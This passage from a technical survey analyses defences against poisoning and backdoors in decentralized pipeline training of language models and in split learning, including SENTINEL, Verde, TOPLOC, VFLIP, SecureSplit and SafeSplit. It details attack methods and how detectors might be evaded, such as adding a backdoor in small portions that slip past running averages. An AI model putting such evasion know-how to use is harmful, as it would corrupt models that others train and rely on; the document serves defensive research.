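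In a harder test, three of eight workers per stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks on activations and gradients. On C4, the loss was 3.831 and F1 was 87.8%, which corresponds to catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly flagging seven honest workers. SENTINEL needs several distance measures, because in this test F1 was only 79.0% with the average absolute difference alone. With any other single measure, F1 was at most 75% and the loss exceeded 6.

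The running average also matters. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the current step's average, precision against delayed activations fell to about 23%, and the loss rose to 6.248.

The detector was less reliable on a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 64 workers, a setting for which it had received little tuning. It caught none of the attackers that added noise, although the noise raised the loss only from 3.723 to 3.738 when added to activations and to 3.805 when added to gradients. It flagged every attacker that used delayed activations, but its precision was 37.5%. Flagging every worker at the stages open to attack would have given the same precision, because 37.5% of them were malicious.

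On a larger model of about four billion parameters, trained on 176 workers, the detector reached an F1 of 79.6%. Its precision was 94.9%, but it missed almost a third of the attackers. The model's loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 in clean training. The detector kept the larger models from collapsing, but its accuracy depended on the model and the attack.

SWARM poses another problem because one undetected attacker can send false values to many verifiers. If these values distort the verifiers' running averages, the verifiers may begin to flag honest workers instead. In a test on 128 rented computers, precision was 100% but recall was only 66.7% against mixed attacks on activations and gradients, though training continued without a collapse.

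Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows how SENTINEL works. This attacker keeps its own running average, pushes an old copy of it towards a chosen target and adds noise. SENTINEL caught all such attackers, whether they altered activations or gradients. However, this is not the hardest case, because the attack discards the real message entirely. A more careful attacker could start from the correct activation and look for a harmful change that stays within all four limits.

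### How far the guarantees go

Dolatabadi and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about attackers that stay undetected. Let $\gamma$ be the share of malicious workers at a stage and $\tau$ the detection threshold. The theorem limits the error that these workers can cause in the stage's average weight gradient to

$$\zeta = \gamma\,G\,\frac{\tau}{L_\Omega(1+\gamma)} .$$

$G$ reflects how strongly the stage and later stages amplify an error, and $L_\Omega$ limits how quickly the distance measure can change. With such an error, training approaches a region around a stationary point (a point where the gradient of the loss is zero). Apart from the effect of ordinary random training noise, the size of this region grows in proportion to $\tau$.

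However, a proportional effect can still be large if many later stages amplify the error, which increases $G$. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold and a simple optimizer with momentum, but the experiments used adaptive thresholds and AdamW.

More seriously, the proof by Dolatabadi and colleagues has a gap. They show that a small change to a message causes only a small change in its distance score, then wrongly infer that an attacker with a small score must have made a small change. For example, a reversed gradient can differ greatly from the true one, yet be about as far from the average if that average is near zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that undetected attacks do limited harm.

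SENTINEL also needs an honest majority at every stage. For $p$ stages with $d$ workers each, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment produces such majorities with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the total number of malicious workers $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}} .$$

The main experiments use 16 stages with eight workers each. At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is then about $64 - 77 = -13$, so the guarantee allows no malicious workers. With 32 workers per stage, it allows about 102 of 512, or 20%.

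The formula is conservative, and calculating the probabilities directly allows about 12 of the 128 workers (about 9%) to be malicious, still far below the 37.5% per stage in the harder tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues could use that share because they placed the attackers themselves and never gave them a majority in any stage. If 37.5% of all workers were malicious and workers were assigned to stages at random, each stage would have roughly a one-in-three chance of lacking an honest majority.

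Public training runs may have more workers per stage. Pluralis, the company where Dolatabadi and colleagues work, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. If all the GPUs had been online at once and split evenly across 32 stages, the formula would have allowed about a quarter of them to be malicious. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a later system in which several devices hold each stage. It lists a run in September 2026 that processed 62.4 billion tokens.

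### Who the organizer has to trust

Besides a majority of honest workers, SENTINEL requires honest verifiers and honest workers at the first stage and the last two. The first stage handles the training text and the last one computes the loss, so an attacker at either end could corrupt training without sending false values between the middle stages. The detector also needs a period with only honest workers to learn what normal messages look like. This took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments, and starting detection earlier led to more false alarms.

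These conditions are reasonable for a project with a central organizer. SWARM already uses computers called trainers to pass messages between workers, and the trainers can also serve as verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU. They also point out that an organizer already needs some reliable workers at every stage in case volunteers leave. But a project without a trusted organizer cannot use SENTINEL in this form.

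### Why a slow backdoor could pass

SENTINEL checks for disruption, and Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors from its scope. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues hides a backdoor in one stage's weights with little disruption. The attacker adds the change to those weights in ten equal portions, 25 steps apart.

A running average with $\beta = 0.9$ keeps only about 7% of its old content after 25 steps ($0.9^{25}$), so it has mostly absorbed the effect of one portion by the time the attacker adds the next. The thresholds also adjust to recent messages. Ordinary training text does not contain the trigger, so it may never produce a large deviation.

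No one seems to have tested SENTINEL against this attack. Several honest copies of the stage would make the attack harder, because their outputs would keep the running average closer to normal.

### Settling disputes with checkpoints

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses recomputation differently. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers and compares hashes of their results. The client accepts the result if the hashes match. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, finds out which provider is wrong.

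The referee first looks for the earliest training step on which the providers disagree. Suppose training takes 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the checkpoints' hashes and finds the first checkpoint where they differ. The providers repeat the 400 steps leading up to it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, then repeat the first disputed group of 20, saving a checkpoint at every step. Finding the disputed step requires each provider to repeat 420 steps, or about 5% of the job.

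The referee then looks for the disputed operation within that step. Both providers list hashes of the inputs and outputs, including activations and activation gradients, of every operation in the forward pass, backward pass and weight update. The referee finds the first difference between the lists. If the providers used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

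This protects the client if at least one provider is honest. It would also expose Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor, because adding extra numbers to the weights is not part of the agreed training program. But if all the providers return the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it.

The method takes at least twice as much computation as training once. A cryptographic proof of correct computation takes far more, at least 10,000 times as much as running the program itself. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a network of 125 million parameters.

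Arun and colleagues leave pipeline training to future work. In their system, each provider trains the whole model, so the others cannot corrupt an honest provider's result. In a pipeline, honest workers train on the attacker's activations. A referee that found the false message later could identify the attacker, but the organizer would have to repeat the affected steps. Running the same job on separate pipelines would avoid repeating them, but a pipeline would give a correct result only if all its workers were honest.

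### Why honest computers get different numbers

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines produce identical results, down to the last bit. They often don't, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1, \qquad 10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 0 .$$

The second sum loses the 1 because the format cannot represent $-99{,}999{,}999$ and rounds it to $-100{,}000{,}000$. GPUs split long sums among many parallel units, and different models split them differently. Two honest workers can therefore get slightly different activations and completely different hashes.

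Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a software library that performs the additions in the same order on every GPU. Fixing the order leaves some parallel units idle. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer than with standard software on an A100, a data-center GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller one. The slowdown on the T4 matters for volunteer projects, which often rely on modest hardware. Dolatabadi and colleagues used T4s for most stages in their SWARM test.

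RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider. Large models usually train with shorter number formats on many GPUs, so the method would need considerable development before it could protect a large pipeline.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) accepts small differences instead of trying to remove them. It checks whether a company that runs a language model for customers is using the promised model. The company records a short fingerprint of the last layer's activations, and a checker later recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint.

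The fingerprint contains the 128 largest numbers in an activation vector, by absolute value, and their positions. Large numbers are useful because rounding affects them less. The software encodes the fingerprint as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the full vectors for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 1,000 times as much space.

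A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For a common 16-bit format, the checker allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ. Where the exponents match, the average difference between the mantissas must be at most 10 and the median at most 8.

These limits separated honest from dishonest computations in all of Ong and colleagues' tests. Different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents, whereas secretly adding instructions to the prompt produced at least 67. Using a different model changed nearly all the exponents.

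Ong and colleagues tested their method on finished models, and it would save less computation in pipeline training. A language model normally generates text one token at a time, but a checker can process the finished text all at once, which is much faster. Training already processes whole passages at once, so a checker would have to do as much work as the stage it was checking. The fingerprint would still reduce storage and network traffic.

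Checking only the 128 largest values in a vector of 4,096 also covers just 3% or so of the activations, and an attacker could leave those alone and alter others. Ong and colleagues say that slight weight updates from fine-tuning are much harder to detect than a different model, and a backdoor that an attacker adds in small portions could look very similar to those updates.

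## Detecting poisoned embeddings in split learning

The server in split learning can only look for embeddings that don't fit with the rest of what it receives. It can't check an embedding by recomputing it, because it has neither the participant's data nor the participant's layers.

In vertical split learning, the server can check whether the participants' embeddings agree, but it can't compare them number by number because each describes different features. It also can't easily remove a suspected participant. Zhao and colleagues, who built BVBench, point out that the model needs an embedding from every participant for every prediction, so removing one usually means rebuilding the whole system. A lender that suspects its insurer therefore needs a defence that works while the insurer still takes part.

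### Checking one participant against the others

In *VFLIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed what they believe is the first backdoor defence designed for this setting. It relies on the attacker adding the trigger only to samples of the target class during training, but to samples of other classes afterwards. If the target class is "repaid", the server never receives the insurer's trigger alongside the bank's embedding of a typical defaulter during training.

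After training, the server takes the embeddings from the last epoch and trains an autoencoder to fill in missing ones. In some steps the autoencoder reconstructs one participant's embedding from all the others, and in other steps from just one. For each new sample, the server then reconstructs every embedding $h_i$ from every other embedding $h_j$ and measures the error:

$$s_{j\to i} = \|\hat{h}_{j\to i} - h_i\|_2 .$$

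An error above $\mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$ counts as a vote against participant $i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that participant's errors in the last epoch and $\rho$ is 2 or 2.5. The server discards a participant's embedding if the votes against that participant exceed half the number of participants. The autoencoder then reconstructs all the embeddings from the remaining ones, and the server's model predicts from these reconstructions.

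Suppose the errors for the insurer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\rho = 2$, the limit is 1.6. With four participants, the server discards the insurer's embedding only if the errors from all three others exceed 1.6.

The table shows results with four participants, one of them malicious. BadVFL is the attack by Xuan and colleagues.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP |
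|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VILLAIN, inferred labels | 86.96% | 3.19% | 76.84% | 75.22% |
| CIFAR-10, VILLAIN, known labels | 99.84% | 2.79% | 75.46% | 73.86% |
| ImageNette, VILLAIN, inferred labels | 96.66% | 2.87% | 74.11% | 71.60% |
| NUS-WIDE, BadVFL, known labels | 99.99% | 12.45% | 82.79% | 79.93% |
| Bank marketing, VILLAIN, known labels | 99.98% | 9.43% | 93.73% | 90.94% |

With three attackers among eight participants, attack success was between 2% and 18%, and accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points.

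VFLIP assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. It also needs one participant's embedding to be fairly predictable from another's. Pieces of the same photograph probably meet this condition, but a bank's records may reveal little about a customer's insurance claims.

Cho and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence. In the last epoch, this attacker adds the trigger to some samples of other classes, so that the autoencoder learns to accept the combination. Attack success against VFLIP rose only slightly. The change also weakened the backdoor, because the server's model was trained on the trigger with several different labels.

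### Filtering samples during training

A server can also remove triggered samples before its model learns from them. It then doesn't have to exclude any participant, and the trigger should have no effect later. Such filtering would not stop the triggerless attack by Liu and colleagues, which leaves the training data clean.

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) filters the embeddings in every training round. The server joins the participants' embeddings for each sample into one vector. It then reduces each vector to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and expands the result with a polynomial transformation. Dou and colleagues found that this increases the distance between clean and poisoned samples relative to the distance between clean ones.

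Next, the server takes the median of each coordinate as the centre and finds the smallest radius $R$ that covers at least half of the samples. To avoid discarding too many clean samples, it enlarges the radius to

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\Big) R ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The server's model learns only from samples within this radius. With a variance of 0.5 the radius grows by 50%, and with a variance of 8.5 by only 10%, because Dou and colleagues take a large variance as a sign of poisoning.

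With one malicious participant out of four and 1% of the embeddings poisoned, SecureSplit cut VILLAIN's success from 76% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 2% on MNIST. It also cut the success of BackSplitVFL, which did well in BVBench, from 72% to 7% on CIFAR-10. The transformation appears to be essential. When Dou and colleagues kept the half of the original embeddings closest to the median, VILLAIN still succeeded 61% of the time. Applying the same rule to the transformed embeddings reduced this to 4%.

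The method assumes that most training samples are clean. This is safe when the attack targets one of ten equal classes, because the attacker can't change labels and so has no reason to poison samples outside that class, which makes up 10% of the data. It is less clear why a single centre should suit all ten classes. Training pushes classes apart, so the filter could discard most samples from a class far from the centre. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 under VILLAIN was 85% with the filter and 84% without it. Dou and colleagues do not report how many clean samples the filter discards, or how accurate the model is when nobody attacks.

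One test used an attacker who knows the centre and the radius, and searches for the strongest trigger that stays within that radius of the centre. This attack succeeded 8% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 14% when three of eight participants were attackers. The attacker adjusted only the trigger's strength, so a trigger with a different pattern might succeed more often.

Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, use the labels, which the server already has. For each class, the server computes a prototype $p_c$, the median of each coordinate over the embeddings with that label. It then describes each sample's embedding $E_k$ by its cosine similarity to all the prototypes:

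$$v_k = \big[\cos(E_k, p_1),\, \dots,\, \cos(E_k, p_C)\big].$$

An embedding is suspicious if $v_k$ lies far from the median of these vectors for its class. For example, a picture labelled "frog" should resemble the prototypes of other classes about as much as other frog pictures do. The server ranks the samples in each class by their distance from the median and discards roughly the fraction $\alpha$ that lie farthest away.

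The default for $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the filter throws away about half of every class even when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among four participants, VILLAIN's success fell from 92% to 6% and BackSplitVFL's from 95% to 5%. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, VILLAIN still succeeded 68% of the time.

The poisoning rate probably explains this difference. Shui and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data. If that means 5% of the whole training set, all of it in the target class, then half of that class carried the trigger, and a filter that removes only 30% of the class must miss some of the poisoned examples. A median also stops being reliable once half of the values are poisoned. ProtoGuard-SL therefore needs most of each class to be clean, and an attacker could break that condition by poisoning more of the target class. The paper's main experiments include no attacker who knows the defence.

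The accuracy figures are also surprising. On CIFAR-10 under VILLAIN, accuracy rose from 80% to 83% although the filter discarded about half of the data, and it was still 82% when the filter discarded 70%. Both papers describe the participants' layers for CIFAR-10 as a four-layer fully connected network. Such networks usually score below 70% on CIFAR-10, even when given the whole image, so either the descriptions or the reported accuracies of 80% or more may be wrong.

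### When clients take turns

*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) defends the version of split learning that *Dullahan* attacks, in which clients hold the labels and the first and last layers. Clients train one after another, and each passes its layers to the next. *SafeSplit* examines how each client's turn changes the server's layers.

The server stores its weights $B_t$ after each turn $t$ and keeps the last $N$ versions, where $N$ is the number of clients. It gives each version two scores. For the first, it applies a discrete cosine transform, which splits the change in the weights into slow and fast variations, and keeps the slow ones:

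$$S_t = \text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1}) .$$

The score is the sum of the distances from $S_t$ to the $N/2 + 1$ nearest other versions. Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to increase it, because new behaviour that contradicts what the network has already learned requires large changes in these slow variations. The second score uses the angle between versions,

$$\theta_{i,j} = \arccos\frac{B_i \cdot B_j}{\|B_i\|\,\|B_j\|} ,$$

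and measures how quickly the direction of the weights shifts from turn to turn.

A version passes if each of its two scores is among the $N/2+1$ lowest. If the newest version fails, the server returns to the most recent one that passes and tells the next client to use the matching first and last layers. The server doesn't ban clients, so a client whose version is wrongly rejected can contribute again later.

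In most tests of SafeSplit, two of ten clients were malicious. One backdoor on CIFAR-10 made the network classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. SafeSplit reduced its success rate from 59.3% to zero, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 62.7%. With a coloured rectangle as the trigger, the success rate fell from 100% to 0.3% and accuracy hardly changed. SafeSplit requires an honest majority, and it stopped the attack when 40% of clients were malicious.

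The rule also rejects much of the training done by honest clients. With ten clients, only six of the last ten versions can pass each test. If every client is honest and their turns look alike, the newest version fails at least 40% of the time. Even so, after 50 rounds without an attack, accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower with SafeSplit (66.6%) than without it (69.3%).

Rieger and colleagues tested more attackers who know the defence than the other papers did. Some attackers added a penalty to their training loss to keep one or both scores low, and in some tests they also knew the server's weights. Another put the backdoor only in the last layers, which the server can't see, but this failed even without a defence. None of these attacks succeeded against SafeSplit. When they varied the poisoned share of a malicious client's data, the lowest value was 25%, so the results do not show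 whether a weaker attack spread over many turns would get past SafeSplit.

### Replacing poisoned activations

*HealSplit* defends split federated learning, in which clients send their activations and labels to a server. The server links each activation to its nearest neighbours and scores it with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. Activations that are close to one another but have few links to the rest should receive low scores, and the server replaces any activation that scores below a threshold.

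The replacements come from a generator that learns to imitate the activations the server flags as clean. The server uses a replacement only if a separate classifier assigns it the right label with high confidence. This classifier learns from two teacher networks, one of which also learns to identify poisoned activations and the client that sent them.

The experiments measure general damage, not backdoors. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with two malicious clients out of ten.

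| What the attackers falsify | No defence | HealSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.90% | 97.17% |
| Inputs | 10.12% | 96.86% |
| Clients' weights | 44.74% | 95.99% |
| Activations | 96.90% | 96.75% |
| Labels | 79.23% | 96.72% |
| Inputs and activations | 9.19% | 93.88% |
| Labels and activations | 64.82% | 93.88% |

False activations alone did no damage to the undefended model, so that row can't show whether HealSplit works against them. The result for clients' weights is hard to explain, because clients upload those weights to a different server and HealSplit only replaces activations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with HealSplit was 53.87% when attackers falsified both inputs and activations. That is low for a ResNet-18, though splitting the data among ten clients may account for some of the loss.

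HealSplit assumes that poisoned activations form a separate group, and that enough clean ones remain to train the generator. MISA makes a client's activations for each class nearly identical and then shifts them, so it might be easy to detect this way, but the HealSplit paper doesn't test it. The paper tests an attacker who tries to give poisoned activations the same scores as clean ones. This noticeably lowered accuracy, although HealSplit still did better than the strongest alternative.

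### What happens when other researchers test the defences

VFLIP did much worse in later papers that used it as a point of comparison. All three tests in the table used VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among four participants.

| Tested by | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 86.96% | 3.19% | 76.84% | 75.22% |
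| Dou and colleagues | 76% | 17% | 84% | 76% |
| Shui and colleagues | 92% | 35% | 80% | 65% |

The tests used different networks, poisoning rates and trigger strengths. Trigger strength alone is unlikely to explain the different results, because VFLIP held up when Cho and colleagues varied it widely. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The last two tests are not entirely independent, since Zhihao Dou worked on both papers.

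SafeSplit also did worse in tests by Dou and colleagues than Rieger and colleagues had reported. With two malicious clients out of ten, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 23% on MNIST, rather than almost never. With SecureSplit, which Dou and colleagues adapted to this setting, the attack succeeded between 4% and 8% of the time on four datasets.

BVBench is a better check, because Zhao and colleagues were not promoting a defence of their own. They tested eight defences, four of them designed for vertical split learning, and averaged the results over nine attacks and all target classes. The table compares VFLIP with GBD, a detector that runs while the model is in use. The second column again gives the success rate a trigger would have if it had no effect, and the F-scores are for ordinary inputs.

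| Dataset | Useless trigger | Success, no defence | Success, VFLIP | Success, GBD | F-score, no defence | F-score, VFLIP | F-score, GBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 25% | 37.33% | 30.56% | 21.24% | 63.73% | 18.73% | 60.85% |
| KUHAR | 5.6% | 20.48% | 6.18% | 15.23% | 62.81% | 0.31% | 59.98% |
| PTB-XL | 20% | 49.48% | 24.44% | 30.05% | 41.86% | 5.12% | 40.51% |
| Vehicle | 33.3% | 73.68% | 33.62% | 37.61% | 83.70% | 22.44% | 81.10% |
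| NUSWIDE | 50% | 82.80% | 50.00% | 71.76% | 78.08% | 41.94% | 74.02% |

VFLIP reduced attack success nearly to that of a useless trigger, but only by ruining the model. On NUSWIDE, the model's F-score was 41.94% on both ordinary and triggered inputs, and attack success was exactly 50%. A model that gives every input the same label would produce these results, because the attack would always succeed when that label is the target and never when the other class is. The satellite data also fit this explanation, since VFLIP cut attack success to below 10% for the three smaller classes but increased it for the largest.

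VFLIP may have failed so badly because it makes every prediction from reconstructed embeddings, even when it has flagged nobody, so poor reconstruction by the autoencoder also harms ordinary predictions. More natural divisions of the data may contain less redundancy than pieces of a photograph. Lower redundancy can't be the only reason, since VFLIP worked on a different version of NUS-WIDE in the original experiments. As with the attacks, the settings chosen for CIFAR-10 may not suit these datasets. KUHAR and Vehicle also have only two participants each. The original voting rule can't flag anyone in that case, because it requires more than one vote and only one other participant can vote. Zhao and colleagues presumably adapted it.

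They conclude that no defence keeps the model accurate, stops attacks and restores correct predictions at once. This is true across the datasets, but some individual results were better than the conclusion suggests. On the vehicle data, GBD reduced attack success to nearly that of a useless trigger and lowered the F-score by less than three points. VFLMonitor, which uses the most likely classes for each participant, nearly restored normal predictions on NUSWIDE, with an F-score of 73.24% on triggered inputs and 76.74% on ordinary ones. On the vehicle data it stopped most attacks, but the model still often gave wrong answers on triggered inputs, where its F-score was only 31.79%. VFLMonitor's performance also depends heavily on how many classes it considers, which the server can't tune without knowing about the attack.

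Zhao and colleagues also object that all four specialized defences rely on clean reference embeddings, which a server would not have. This overstates what VFLIP requires, since Cho and colleagues trained it on embeddings from the poisoned run itself. It does need the trigger to appear only rarely with other classes in the last epoch.

BVBench did not include SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL, so the low attack success rates reported against these defenses have not been tested in a comparable way. SafeSplit and HealSplit are designed for other forms of split learning, which the benchmark does not cover.

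The simple measure that separated successful attacks from ordinary embeddings in BVBench could itself serve as a defence. Zhao and colleagues score an embedding by its largest number in absolute value, $r$:

$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2\,(1 - F(r))\big),$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings from the same participant whose largest number is no greater than $r$. An embedding whose largest number exceeds 99% of those seen in training scores 0.02. The check needs no labels, so a server could use it while making predictions. BackSplitVFL already limits the size of its embeddings, but sets the limit at the largest clean value, which is itself unusual. An attacker could choose a lower limit to avoid this check, probably at some cost to the backdoor. In the benchmark, attacks that were harder to separate from ordinary embeddings mostly failed.
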